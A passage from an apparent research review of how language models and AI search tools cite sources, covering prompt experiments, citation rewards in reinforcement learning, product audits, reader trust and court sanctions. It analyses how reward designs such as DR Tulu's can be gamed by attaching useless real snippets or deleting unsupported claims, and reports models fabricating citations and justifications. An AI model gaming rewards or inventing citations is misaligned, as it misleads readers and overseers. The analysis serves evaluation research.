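| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.5 → 5.1 | 42.5 → 42.5 | 5.1 |
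| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7 → 4.9 | 37.1 → 38.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4 → 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.4 | 42.4 |

Three models almost stopped naming articles, and their accuracy hardly changed. Qwen, which could correctly identify the governing article far more often than the others, kept more than half of its citations and lost 2.3 points of accuracy. One would expect this if the models dropped their lowest-confidence citations, but four models are too few to establish that, and Liao doesn't show that the citations Qwen kept were correct.

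Liao cautions that the experiment doesn't show that every suppressed citation was ungrounded. For GPT-4o-mini, the possible loss is small. Before the change, about 8% of its answers named the governing article, often along with others. Even if the new sentence removed all of those correct citations, about 77 of the roughly 85 answers in every 100 that stopped naming an article would have named only wrong ones. A developer would prefer the original prompt only if they considered omitting a correct citation more than nine times as bad as giving a false one. This somewhat overstates the new sentence's benefit, because the strict matching can count a relevant alternative article as wrong.

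Qwen's result is harder to judge. About 53% of its original answers named the governing article, and 44% named only other articles. The sentence removed citations from 39% of answers, and anywhere from almost none to almost all of those citations could have been right.

The models that stopped naming articles still referred to the law in general terms. Of the three models' answers without an article number, 85.7% used phrases such as "under the Civil Code". Readers can catch a wrong article number by looking it up, but they can check almost nothing in a reference to a whole code.

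### Rewards for looking well sourced

An instruction affects one answer, while a training reward changes how the model answers in general. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score depends on the number of citations and nobody checks them, a false citation raises the score as much as a good one.

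Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. In 86% of pairs, it scored the post-trained model's answer higher than that of the base model, which has had no post-training. This shows that a judge who looked only at such features would reward heavy citation. But Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, so the experiment doesn't establish that such rewards caused the heavy citation. Naboulsi also points out that ordinary instruction-following could explain the fabricated citations.

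In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609, about elevenfold. Longer answers account for only part of this, since citations per word rose about sixfold. Every case name extracted from a set of the trained model's answers passed a check of its form, which doesn't show that the case exists.

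Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the reward for length pushed answers up to the 256-token limit, which cut off the line where the model was supposed to write "Yes" or "No". The share of answers with that line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how more citations affect reasoning, though it is good evidence that rewarding citation count produces more citations.

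### How the DR Tulu reward scores a claim

DR Tulu is an open 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations to short extracts, or snippets. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained it mainly on a reward for content, which a judge model assigned using a list of criteria for each question. They added a separate citation reward that does check the sources:

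$$\text{citation reward} = 0.6 \times \text{average claim score} + 0.4 \times \text{share of cited snippets that exist}$$

The second term compares the cited identifiers with those the search tools returned. It catches invented sources, but citing a real snippet earns full credit even if the snippet has nothing to do with the claim. An answer with no citations gets zero for this term.

For the first term, a judge model gives each claim a recall and a precision, and the claim's score is their F1. If the claim has a citation, recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partially supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If the claim has no citation, precision is 1, and recall is 0 if the judge decides the claim needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't.

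| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, relevant snippet but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, irrelevant snippet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting precision to 1 for uncited claims gives the full score to a sentence that rightly has no citation. A claim that needs a citation but lacks one still scores 0, the same as a false citation, because F1 is zero whenever recall is zero.

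With equal scores, the best policy for a claim that certainly needs a citation is to cite, however small the probability *p* that the snippet supports it, as under a citation requirement. This is because an omission scores 0 whether or not any source supports the claim. The threshold for citing is therefore effectively 0, rather than the 0.5 of a neutral reward.

The reward discourages citation only where the judge may decide that none is needed. If the judge requires a citation with probability *q*, leaving the claim uncited earns 1 − *q* on average. Citing earns *p* if partial support is ignored, so citing is better when *p* is above 1 − *q*. This threshold is 0.1 for a claim with a 90% chance of needing a citation and 0.7 for a nearly obvious claim with a 30% chance.

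The second term can make a false citation score better than an omission. If an answer has ten claims that all need citations, a model that cites nothing gets a reward of 0, while one that attaches a real but useless snippet to every claim gets 0.4. This advantage disappears once an answer has some good citations. With eight supported claims, each citing a different snippet, the reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.88, whether the model leaves the other two claims uncited or attaches useless snippets to them. Only invented identifiers score worse than omission, since two of them would lower the second term to 8/10 and the reward to 0.80.

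The reward also depends on how much support the judge requires. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines its two citation terms with the same weights, and it instructs the judge to count a statement as fully supported when the snippet backs most of it. A claim with one unsupported detail can therefore receive full marks.

On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. Citing more readily would be unlikely to raise both on its own, so the model probably got better at matching claims to sources. Precision also ended well above recall, although the citation reward favours citing every claim that needs it. Training may not have reached the best policy under that reward, because DR Tulu first learned from examples that mostly came from GPT-5 and the citation reward was only one of several.

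Shao and colleagues also switched off the citation reward for most of the training. They stopped using it after 650 steps, because it had levelled off and was slow to compute, and restored it for steps 3,350 to 4,000 after citation performance dropped. In a side experiment, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward. On the scientific benchmark, where half the score depends on citation precision and recall, the model scored 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. Both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so this doesn't show how the model would cite if it had never had one. The later drop suggests that the reward helps maintain good citations over a long run.

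### Adding a penalty for false citations

Scoring a false citation −λ instead of 0, with the other claim scores unchanged, would make the best policy more conservative. Ignoring partial support, the threshold for a claim that needs a citation would then be the one given earlier for when a false citation is λ times as bad as an omission. With λ at 0, as in DR Tulu, the model should cite everything, including all ten claims used earlier to illustrate the theory. With λ at 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the model would cite the first eight. With λ at 4, the threshold is 0.8 and it would cite the first five.

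The reward term for citing existing snippets would still encourage a model with no good source to attach one useless citation. In an answer with ten claims, each point on a claim's score changes the reward by 0.06, so a 4-point penalty for the useless citation lowers it by 0.24. But the first citation to a real snippet adds 0.4, for a net gain of 0.16. A developer could remove this incentive by giving full marks on that term to answers that cite nothing.

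The reward also averages over claims, so the model can raise its score by deleting claims it can't support. If it cites the best five of the ten claims and leaves the others uncited, the average score with λ at 4 is 0.30. Deleting the uncited five raises the average to 0.60. Adding sentences that need no citation also raises the average. DR Tulu's content reward discourages deletion because answers that leave out important points score lower on it.

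A penalty also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one good citation in five. With λ at 4, even a citation certain to be right has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the model would gain nothing by citing.

Some developers penalize excess citations rather than false ones. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes an agent when its ratio of citations to sources exceeds 3.5. This stops an agent from citing the same few sources repeatedly, but a review with a handful of false citations stays under the limit. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has a judge score how much of the required evidence a search agent's citations cover and, separately, how many of the citations are redundant or irrelevant. This discourages the agent from citing everything it finds, but it also counts a second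 source for the same fact as redundant, even when a reader would welcome the confirmation.

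## Audits of search engines and research agents

Audits test products as users get them. Auditors send questions to a search engine or research agent, collect the answers and check the citations against their sources. They can measure how well a product cites, but they usually can't see its citation rule, prompt or search method.

### Four search engines in 2023

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of statements on average (recall), and that 74.5% of citations supported their statement (precision). Partial support counted only where several sources together covered the whole statement. The products are no longer current, but the differences between them are still instructive.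 Recall and precision below are percentages, and usefulness is the annotators' average rating from 1 to 5.

| Engine | Recall | Precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

Bing Chat cited more conservatively than Perplexity, giving a source for about 66% of its statements compared with about 95%. Per 100 statements, Perplexity gave 10 more correct citations and 19 more false ones, so its approach was better only if omitting a citation is nearly twice as bad as giving a false one. These figures are rough estimates because they assume one citation per cited statement, and some statements had several.

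A system that rarely cites does not necessarily choose its citations carefully. On the same assumption, YouChat gave citations for about 17% of its statements, a lower share than Bing Chat, yet its citations were the least reliable of all. Per 100 statements, it gave about 6 false citations, almost as many as Bing Chat's 7, but less than a fifth as many correct citations as Bing Chat.

Annotators rated the answers with the least precise citations as the most useful. The correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96, but it is based on only four data points, one per engine, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. Liu and colleagues suspect that the correlation arises because some engines copy text from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations supported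 those statements, but the statements did little to answer the question. Engines whose wording was closer to their sources also tended to have higher precision. Bing Chat's high precision may therefore be due as much to copying as to how it decided when to cite.

### Links that work and facts that fail

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited research agents built on 14 models. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with links. The prompt required a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The 130 questions came from two sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp.

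A program extracted every link along with the sentences it was meant to support, and each pair went through three checks:

1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the claim, according to a judge model that reads up to 5,000 characters of it?
3. Does the page support the specific facts in the claim, according to a judge model? Facts that are missing from the page, contradicted by it or uncertain all fail.

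The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first column is the percentage of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
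| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

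The share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% to 77%, even though the links in all of these reports generally opened and led to pages on the right topic. The three open models produced a cited report at all for only 17% to 40% of questions.

The support figures probably make false citations look more common than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the page supports only the last of three sentences, the other two count against the citation, although it may have been meant only for the last. Some missing citations are therefore counted as false ones. It is also unclear from the paper whether the third check used the same 5,000-character limit as the second. If it did, evidence beyond that limit would have counted as missing.

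The sample may also be smaller than it seems. Rates such as 96.7% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions, but every rate in the first column is possible with 30. If each model answered only 30 questions, small differences between models mean little.

### Do models that cite more cite less accurately?

Onweller and colleagues conclude that citation quantity trades off against accuracy. OpenAI's models gave the most citations and had support rates of 39% to 59%, while two of Anthropic's models reached 69% and 77%. The researchers suggest that a model citing many sources has to spread its attention over more text and mixes up facts, and that citing selectively may work better than citing exhaustively.

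The evidence for this is weak because the analysis compares companies, whose models differ in much besides how often they cite, and doesn't adjust for report length. The paper gives a total citation count for only one model, GPT-5 Mini (1,272), so readers can't test the relationship model by model.

The individual models don't fit the pattern well either. GPT-5.2 had a higher support rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Google's models don't fit the pattern even when averaged by company. Onweller and colleagues place them in the middle, but Google's average support rate of 47% is below the 50% of OpenAI's models, which cited the most.

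They also point out that Opus 4.5 had the best support rate despite completing fewer reports than any OpenAI model, and take this as a sign of selective citation. But failing to produce a cited report is different from leaving doubtful claims uncited within one. If the failures were mostly on hard questions, leaving those questions out of the average would also raise a model's support rate. Counting each failed report as zero would lower Haiku 4.5's rate from 69% to about 57%, slightly below GPT-5.2's. Opus 4.5 would still come first, with 69%.

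### More searching, less support

In a second, better-controlled test, Onweller and colleagues took two models and changed only the maximum number of tool calls, meaning the searches and other actions an agent may take before it writes. The table gives the percentage of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
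| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

As the agents went from 2 to 150 calls, the facts in their reports matched the cited pages less and less often. This support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6, an average of 42. At every setting, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant.

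The downward trend is convincing because both models declined, Opus 4.6 fairly steadily, but the exact figures are less convincing. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest between 100 and 150. The paper doesn't report how many questions or citations are behind each figure, and the two-call figures may be based on very few citations (11 correct out of 14 would give 78.6%). GPT-5.4 also scored 47.7% in the main comparison, higher than its score here at any limit of 10 or more calls.

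Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. That is plausible, but a higher limit probably changes the report as well. An agent that has searched more can write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. It may also read less of each source, and in Chaganti's experiment, described earlier, support depended heavily on how much of each source the model could read.

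Precision can also fall while the number of correct citations rises. Suppose an agent gives 10 citations after a short search, 8 of them correct, and 50 after a long one, 29 of them correct. Precision falls from 80% to 58%, but the reader gets 21 more correct citations along with 19 more false ones. The longer search is worth it only if the harm from a false citation is at most about 1.1 times the benefit of a correct one. The published percentages don't show whether the number of correct citations rose.

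### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, which are short written answers with links, above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that about one in nine claims in these answers lacked support from the cited sources. News outlets reported the figure in November 2026.

They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They also downloaded the text of the cited pages, except those on social media. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with all the pages that its overview cited. It gave each claim one of five labels:

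| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11.0%. Two human annotators checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98.

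The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims could be too high. Many of these claims were in overviews that also cited social media pages, which weren't in the model's input. If those pages supported every such claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between Google writing an overview and the crawler saving the page. But a vague match doesn't let a reader confirm the whole claim, and counting vague matches as failures would raise the rate to 15.4%.

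Whichever rate is right, it doesn't measure the share of false citations, because Xu and colleagues tested each claim against all the cited pages together and passed it if any of them supported it. A claim with a link to the wrong page, or with no link at all, would pass if the right page appeared elsewhere in the overview. Their audit tests whether an overview stays within its sources, but not where Google places the citations.

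Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Does the Citation Matter?*, with much worse results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it. HallOumi, a model trained to check claims against documents, found support for 47.1% of the statements it could score. It was stricter than human coders, so they corrected for this and estimate the rate at 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

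They also counted statements without citations, so their data cover both kinds of error. The overviews made 19,789 factual statements, not counting headings and conversational text, and cited a source for about 75% of them. Using the corrected estimate, recall over all factual statements was between 35% and 48%, depending on whether the unreadable cited pages supported their statements.

Xu and colleagues' figure for health topics was 94.8%, though from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap between the audits to the other audit's simpler questions and different verifier. The questions probably explain only part of it, since the uncorrected support rate in their own audit fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and restricting the analysis to short questions changed little. The stricter test of link placement in one audit is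 likely to matter too, because a statement linked to the wrong page fails that test but can pass in the other audit. No one has scored the same overviews both ways, so we don't know how large that effect is.

The health audit also found overviews with no citations, which made up 6.4% of the answers to low-risk questions and 17.6% of those to high-risk ones. Google still gave the advice in these answers and left out only the sources, so the higher rate for high-risk questions is not evidence of caution. The questions that got uncited answers were much longer on average, and their length may have caused the missing citations. Among short questions, uncited answers were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

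### What the TREC scores reward

TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track scores only the first citation in each sentence and gives half marks for partial support. The scores therefore reflect how readily a system cites at all, but further citations in the same sentence don't affect them, whether good or bad.

In the 2025 results that Upadhyay and colleagues report, about half of the runs (complete sets of answers from one system) had identical precision and recall, as happens when every sentence has a citation. Among the rest, the run grilllab-gpt45-gen had the widest gap, with precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.31, which implies that about 40% of its sentences had no citation. Citing less often didn't make its citations especially reliable, since another run, r_4method_ag_gpt41, had almost the same precision (0.50) while citing a source for about 96% of its sentences.

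The best-supported run, no-llm-refined, scored 0.84 on both measures but conveyed only 12% of the essential facts that assessors had listed for each question. The run that conveyed the most, 50%, scored 0.37 for support. Well-supported sentences, like Bing Chat's copied statements, can fail to address the question. But support and coverage don't always conflict, since a run called nugget-generation scored 0.78 for support and conveyed 38% of the facts.

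*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a different limit for the biomedical track. Systems answer health questions in up to 250 words and may attach up to three references to each sentence. The "citation support rate" is the share of all references that support their sentence, which is precision. "Citation coverage" is the share of sentences with at least one supporting reference, which is closer to what other studies call recall.

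This scoring can reward extra references. If each reference has an independent 50% chance of supporting a sentence, one reference gives expected coverage of 50%, while three give 87.5%. The support rate is 50% either way, and falls only if the extra references are weaker than the first, as Buchmann and Gurevych found for most models. Limiting references to three caps the gain from adding more.

Across the 17 runs with complete expert ratings, runs with higher coverage mostly had higher support rates too, with a correlation of about 0.92. This is partly because a sentence counts as covered only if a reference supports it. But the correlation also suggests that the systems differed more in how well they matched sources to sentences than in how strict they were about citing. For example, one run scored about 85% on both measures, and another scored 31% for coverage and 23% for support.

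Whether one system seems more conservative than another can depend on the verifier, as two runs from the University of Amsterdam show. The run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 74% coverage and a 92% support rate, while the run with a 70-billion-parameter model had 88% coverage and a 79% support rate, which looks like a trade-off. When an automatic judge did the scoring instead, the trade-off disappeared, because both runs had a support rate of about 98% and the larger model still had much higher coverage.

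### Accuracy paired with a count

Long research reports pose a different problem for recall, because there is no natural list of everything a report should cite. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, get around this by pairing citation accuracy with a count. They gave agents 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A judge model extracted each pair of statement and web address, removed duplicates and decided whether the page supported the statement. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) writes the two measures as

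$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}} \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}N_{s,t}$$

Here *T* is the set of tasks, and for each task *t*, *N*ᵤ is the number of unique pairs and *N*ₛ is the number with support. Researchers still use both measures, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026). Newer systems have replaced those tested in the original 2025 results, but the results illustrate what using the two measures together adds.

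| System (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

Perplexity's research agent cites more accurately than Gemini's. Dividing effective citations by accuracy suggests that Gemini's agent gave about 137 citations per report, 25 of them false, while Perplexity's gave about 35, 3 of them false. Gemini's reports therefore had about 80 more supported citations and 22 more false ones. The extra citations are worth having unless a false citation does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a supported one does good. OpenAI's agent had fewer effective citations and lower accuracy than Gemini's.

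The two Claude models are evidence against a general trade-off between quantity and accuracy, because the newer one gave more than three times as many supported citations as the older one at nearly the same accuracy. Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro, by contrast, gave few supported citations, and most of its citations were false.

The number of effective citations does not measure recall, though. A longer report can have a higher count just because of its length, and uncited claims don't affect either measure. An agent that wrote 100 cited sentences and 100 uncited ones could score the same as an agent that wrote only the cited ones. The count is also hard to interpret if a reader wanted a short answer.

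More recent results on other measures suggest the problem remains. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system reached only 65% on citation quality on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity. DRACO uses detailed scoring criteria, so this figure isn't comparable with the accuracies in the table.

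### Why the same rule can look strict or lax

An audit that reports both precision and recall is enough for some decisions. A buyer who considers false citations very harmful could have preferred Bing Chat to Perplexity in 2023 without knowing how either worked. But the audit can't show whether a stricter citation rule caused the difference between them.

An auditor might mistake a difference in search quality for a difference in citation policy. Suppose two products each make ten claims, and both cite a source whenever their well-calibrated confidence that it supports the claim is above 0.8. The first product finds passages with a 95% chance of support for nine of its claims. The second finds passages with an 85% chance of support for four claims and nothing better than 40% for the other six. The first product therefore cites sources for nine claims and the second for four, so the first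 looks eager and the second conservative, although both follow the same rule. The second product would also have lower precision, at about 85% compared with 95%.

The choice of questions also affects measured recall, so the same engine would look less thorough in an audit with mostly hard questions. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, average recall was 58.5% on Google searches for which Wikipedia had an answer and 47.8% on questions from other sources, while precision fell only from 76.1% to 72.3%. They suspect that the engines wrote more unsupported statements when their searches found no direct answer.

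In part of TREC's 2025 evaluation, retrieval is held constant: all teams write their answers from the same ranked list of passages. Citation precision still ranged from 0.29 to 0.84, so retrieval can't account for all the differences between systems. However, the teams also used different models, prompts and ways of selecting passages from the list.

Finished answers also don't show where a citation went wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through research systems in which one agent gathers notes and another, the orchestrator, writes the report. In one case, the notes cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, but the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. In another, the researching agent took a percentage from one document and cited a different one. An auditor would count the first as an omission and the second as a false citation,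 and might attribute both to the system's strictness. Changing the threshold for citing would fix neither, because the system had found the right source each time but failed to cite it.

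## What false and missing citations cost readers

People who favor conservative citation assume that a false citation does more harm than a missing one. Whether it does depends on what readers do with citations. A false citation can make a claim look better supported than it is, but a reader who opens the source may spot the error and lose only a minute. A missing citation leaves the reader to find a source or take the claim on trust.

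### Trust in random links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own, and it answered in up to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five numbered citations. For some participants the links came from a web search for the answer, and for others at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

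Average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the gain came from the first citation. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for demographics. Random citations still raised it by about 0.13 points over no citations, 0.27 less than relevant ones did.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. The evidence is thin, because the difference is only 0.13 and the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A safer reading is that people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but no less than answers with no links.

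Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. They trusted the answers they checked less, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, since people may check answers they already doubt. Checked answers with random links had an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as answers without citations. Finding a random link didn't noticeably lower participants' trust in the chatbot's later answers.

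Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on public affairs. Including the references raised trust by 0.09 on a 7-point scale. For seven of the questions, some participants saw a version with one broken or irrelevant reference. This lowered trust by 0.02, which could easily be chance. The other references were unchanged, which may explain why these participants didn't react to bad links, whereas participants in the study by Ding and colleagues did react when they saw only bad links.

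In both experiments, the answers were worded the same regardless of their links. The results therefore show that a false citation can make people trust an answer somewhat more, but not that anyone came to believe something false because of it. People also trusted uncited answers almost as much as cited ones, so a false claim may mislead them nearly as much without a citation.

### How often readers open a source

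In ordinary use, people check even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers collected the overviews in April, by which time some could have changed, and matched clicks against only the first three sources in each.

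People who have been told to judge accuracy don't check much more. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked them only about 12% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the larger studies.

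In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied references into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

Time is one likely reason. In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, a judgment took 33 to 46 seconds even with the source text on the screen. At that pace, a report with 35 citations would take 19 to 27 minutes to check.

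When few readers check citations, a false citation does more harm because it usually goes unnoticed. A correct citation is also less valuable, since few readers use it to confirm the claim. Both effects favour conservative citation.

### Who paid for invented cases in court

Courts are an exception because the opposing side has a strong motive to check citations. Court records also show the consequences of false citations and who bore them.

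*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* began as a family dispute over an Oregon winery. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. The defendants pointed out the first two fake cases in April 2025, but the plaintiffs' next brief, in May, cited six more.

The plaintiffs then filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law, now without citations. This hid from the reader that the claims' only sources had been invented, and the judge called it an attempted cover-up. Some AI systems do the same thing when they delete a false citation but keep the sentence.

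A federal judge ordered two lawyers to pay about $110,000 in fines and fees for AI errors, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The lead lawyer owed a $15,500 penalty, and the two lawyers together owed $94,704.38 for the defendants' costs and legal fees. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the local lawyer's share of those fees was 15% because he had failed to take a meaningful part in the case.

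The penalty followed amounts set by an Oregon appeals court: $500 for each of 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of eight fabricated quotations. The judge added the defendants' legal fees, which came to about $4,100 for each of the 23 items, partly because a lawyer might otherwise decide that the fixed penalty was worth paying.

The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently, without deciding whether they were right about the winery. The judge found that the lead plaintiff shared responsibility with her lawyers and had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. In June 2026 the lead lawyer had still not paid the $15,500 penalty, and in July the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case.

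The damage was easier to repair in another Oregon case, *Williams v. Honl* (Chief Judge Lagesen, 2026). The court ordered the lawyers who had submitted fabricated law to pay $8,044.25 for the other side's fees. It gave them 28 days to file a new brief and their opponent another 49 days to respond. The appeal continued, with a delay of up to 11 weeks.

Opponents don't always get their money back when a court filing contains fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case described in *Is this Citation on Point?*, the court refused to award sanctions to the opposing lawyers because they hadn't alerted it to them. False citations also take court time away from other people's cases. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that after the dismissal, the court's chief justice said time spent on fabricated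 arguments "comes at the expense of other cases".

These cases show that inventing a source can do far more damage than leaving the citation out. They are weaker evidence about the average false citation, since somebody caught these and a court punished them. They also can't show how much harm omissions do, because no court order follows when a brief leaves out a case that would have helped the client and nobody notices.

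### Real cases cited for the wrong page

A lawyer can expose an invented case with a database search, but a citation to a real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch.

*Is this Citation on Point?* tested whether language models could catch planted citation errors. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions. In lawyers' briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of wrong page numbers.

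In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier case as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The correct page was 364, but the altered citation gave page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something that isn't there. In the paper's analysis, GPT-5 invented a reason like this for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. Such a reason could reassure a lawyer who read the model's explanation instead of the page.

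The models that caught more errors often rejected more valid citations too. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of citations to the wrong page but also rejected 34.9% of valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%. Suppose a document has 100 citations, ten of them to the wrong page, and a system deletes every citation its checker rejects. With GPT-4o as the checker, it would remove about 6 bad citations and 31 good ones, and with Opus 4.6 about 4 of each. Choosing GPT-4o would therefore avoid two or three more false citations but omit about 28 more valid ones, which is worthwhile only if a false citation is more than eleven times as bad as an omission.

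A stricter prompt, which instructed the models to check the page itself for the quoted words, helped some models much more than others. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 would catch 1.5 more errors in the same 100 citations and lose about one more good citation. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about two more errors but lose 22 good citations.

A wrong page number may be one of the milder kinds of false citation, since a reader who opens the case can still find the right page. Citing a case that doesn't support the claim on any page is worse. If models also assess such cases by topic, as they seem to do with wrong pages, the most harmful of these citations could go undetected too.

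### When leaving something out does more harm

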